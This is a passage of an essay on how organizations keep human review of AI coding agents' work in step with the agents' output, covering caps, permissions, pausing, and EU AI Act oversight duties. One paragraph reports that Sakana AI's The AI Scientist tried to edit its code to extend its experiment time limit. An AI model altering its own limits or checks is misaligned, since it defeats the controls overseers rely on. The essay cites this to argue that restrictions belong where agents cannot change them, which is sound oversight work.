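A limit on each submitter may not reduce the total number of submissions. In October 2026 the preprint server arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, which it explained in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Submissions had reached 40,363 in September. In October they rose to 42,152, a record at the time, according to Times Higher Education. The limit didn't affect people who would have submitted two papers or fewer, and it couldn't stop new people from submitting. Submissions might have risen even more without it.

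The Decoder reports that the server had already adopted a policy of relying more on outside peer review to filter review and position papers, to spare its volunteer moderators. CERN Courier (2026) reports that authors who submit unchecked AI output risk a year's suspension. But a suspension requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to papers that don't exist, so somebody still has to look for it.

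A company can limit its own fleet more directly. It should cap the fleet's total output, because a cap of eight changes per agent still lets the total double if someone doubles the number of agents. It should also limit the size of each change, or agents may submit fewer but longer ones.

A limit on open changes keeps agents to the reviewers' pace. Five reviewers who each take 12 minutes per change finish 25 changes an hour. If agents stop starting new tasks whenever 50 changes are open, a change gets through review in about two hours on average. When a reviewer is ill, the agents slow down without anyone revising a forecast. Agents already at work will push the queue somewhat above the limit, and the others may sit idle. This idle time is the main drawback, but it usually costs little compared with a reviewer's time.

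### Adding reviewers

Adding reviewers makes sense in a long shortage, but it can make a short one worse. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of a large IBM operating system, wrote that adding people to a late software project makes it later, a claim now known as Brooks's law. New people need training from those who are already busy, and larger teams need more coordination.

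Suppose a team has 150 review hours a week, needs 200, and adds two reviewers. For the first six weeks, neither can approve changes alone, and each takes up five hours a week of an experienced reviewer's time, so capacity falls to 140 hours. After training, each new reviewer contributes 25 hours a week and the experienced reviewers get their time back, so capacity rises to 200. The team loses 60 hours during training and recovers them in just over a week. But if the shortage would have lasted only a month, the team would have been better off not adding reviewers.

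Training could take much longer for complicated code. There is little evidence on how long it takes to learn to review agents' work, so a team should measure it by checking when new reviewers catch planted errors as often as experienced ones do.

Getting more hours from existing reviewers is quicker, and some evidence suggests it helps. When Murphy-Hill and colleagues asked developers how they managed their own attention, setting aside more time for review roughly tied for first among eight methods. But this approach has limits, because developers may already spend more time on review than they want to. Houck cites research in which developers said they would ideally spend about 7% of their time on code review, which is less than three hours of a 40-hour week. The median developer in Murphy-Hill's survey already spends 6 to 10 hours a week.

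### Narrowing permissions and pausing agents

An operator can also reduce the demand for review by letting agents do less. If an agent can't change the live database, nobody has to approve its database commands. Passi and Singh call this kind of control "steering" because it shapes the agent's work before the run starts.

To reduce review demand, the operator has to forbid the action outright. Requiring permission for a previously allowed action adds to review demand, and it makes the agent safer only if someone reads the requests. In the earlier example, 25 agents made 500 permission requests a day, which took about two hours to judge. If a quarter of those requests are to install software, forbidding installation saves about half an hour a day. Some tasks will then fail, or a person will have to install the software first.

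The restriction also has to be somewhere the agent can't change it. Passi and Singh describe a test of The AI Scientist, a research system from Sakana AI. When experiments ran past their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

Pausing agents is the fastest way to stop demand from growing. It doesn't have to include the whole fleet. Suppose a team with 50 review hours a day faces a backlog of 300 changes, or 60 hours of work, and 25 coding agents keep adding 40 hours a day:

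| Coding agents paused | New work a day | Hours left for the backlog | Days to clear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 hours | 10 hours | 6 |
| Half | 20 hours | 30 hours | 2 |
| All | 0 hours | 50 hours | 1.2 |

Pausing half the agents achieves most of the benefit. A full pause makes more sense when all the agents may share a dangerous fault. Some agents, such as those that install urgent security fixes, may be too important to stop, so the organization should list them in advance.

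### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classifies as high-risk, including some used in education and employment. An ordinary coding agent usually isn't in this group, but an agent that screens job applicants probably is.

The two main articles on oversight do not apply yet. Their obligations were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending law passed in July postponed them. According to the law firm Garrigues, they will now start on December 2, 2027 for systems in listed areas such as employment, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as toys.

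Article 14 of the EU AI Act mainly requires providers to design systems that people can oversee. As Mitchell and colleagues summarize the Act, overseers must be able to notice anomalies, interpret outputs, avoid relying on them too much, and override or reverse them. For remote biometric identification, Article 14 also generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it, which at least doubles the number of reviews.

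Article 26 requires deployers, the organizations that use a system, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk. The July law left the staffing rule unchanged (updated text copied in Eduverse, *Obligations of providers and deployers*).

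The article sets no number of reviewers or hours and lets deployers organize their own resources, so a company could comply with a small team. But if its reviewers have ten seconds for decisions that need ten minutes, it would be hard to argue that they have the necessary support.

The amending law, published on EUR-Lex, also lets the Commission limit some requirements, including Article 14 but not Article 26, for products for which other EU safety laws already provide equal protection. Separately, organizations must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, whether or not their AI systems are high-risk, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

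### Choosing a response

When hours are short, a team should spend them where they prevent the most harm per minute:

harm prevented per minute = chance of a serious fault × chance that review catches it × cost of the fault ÷ minutes of review

Suppose 1% of changes have a serious fault and a reviewer catches 60% of those. If a fault in payment code costs $20,000, a 12-minute review prevents an expected $120 of harm, or $10 a minute. If a fault in a dependency update costs $200, a 5-minute review prevents an expected $1.20, or 24 cents a minute. A reviewer who earns $60 an hour costs $1 a minute, so review is worth its cost for the payment code but not for the dependency update.

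This formula isn't safe for irreversible harm, such as deleted customer records or leaked private data. As with IT overruns, a few extreme cases can dominate the average, and a small team may never have seen one. Work that risks such harm should keep its full review however long the queue gets.

The right response then depends on how long the shortage will last:

| Expected shortage | Faults are cheap and easy to undo | Faults are expensive or impossible to undo |
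|---|---|---|
| A few days | Defer the work | Pause some of the agents |
| A few weeks | Review a random sample | Cap the agents' output at what reviewers can check |
| Several months | Automate review for agents with a good record | Train more reviewers, and keep the cap until they are ready |

If nobody knows how long the shortage will last, capping the agents' output is a sensible first step because the organization can lift the cap within minutes. Automatic checks on tests and size help in every case, as does forbidding unnecessary actions.

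The review lead should have the authority to slow the fleet without asking the manager whose targets depend on the fleet's output. The lead sees the queue first and knows whether reviewers are still reading what they approve. Passi and Singh warn that overseers without authority or resources become "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for failures they could not prevent.

The organization should agree beforehand on what triggers a slowdown of the fleet, such as utilization above 90% for two days or a fall in the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. Any reviewer should be able to stop a single agent immediately. A manager who wants the fleet back at full speed should first have to provide the missing review hours or accept in writing which work will go unreviewed.
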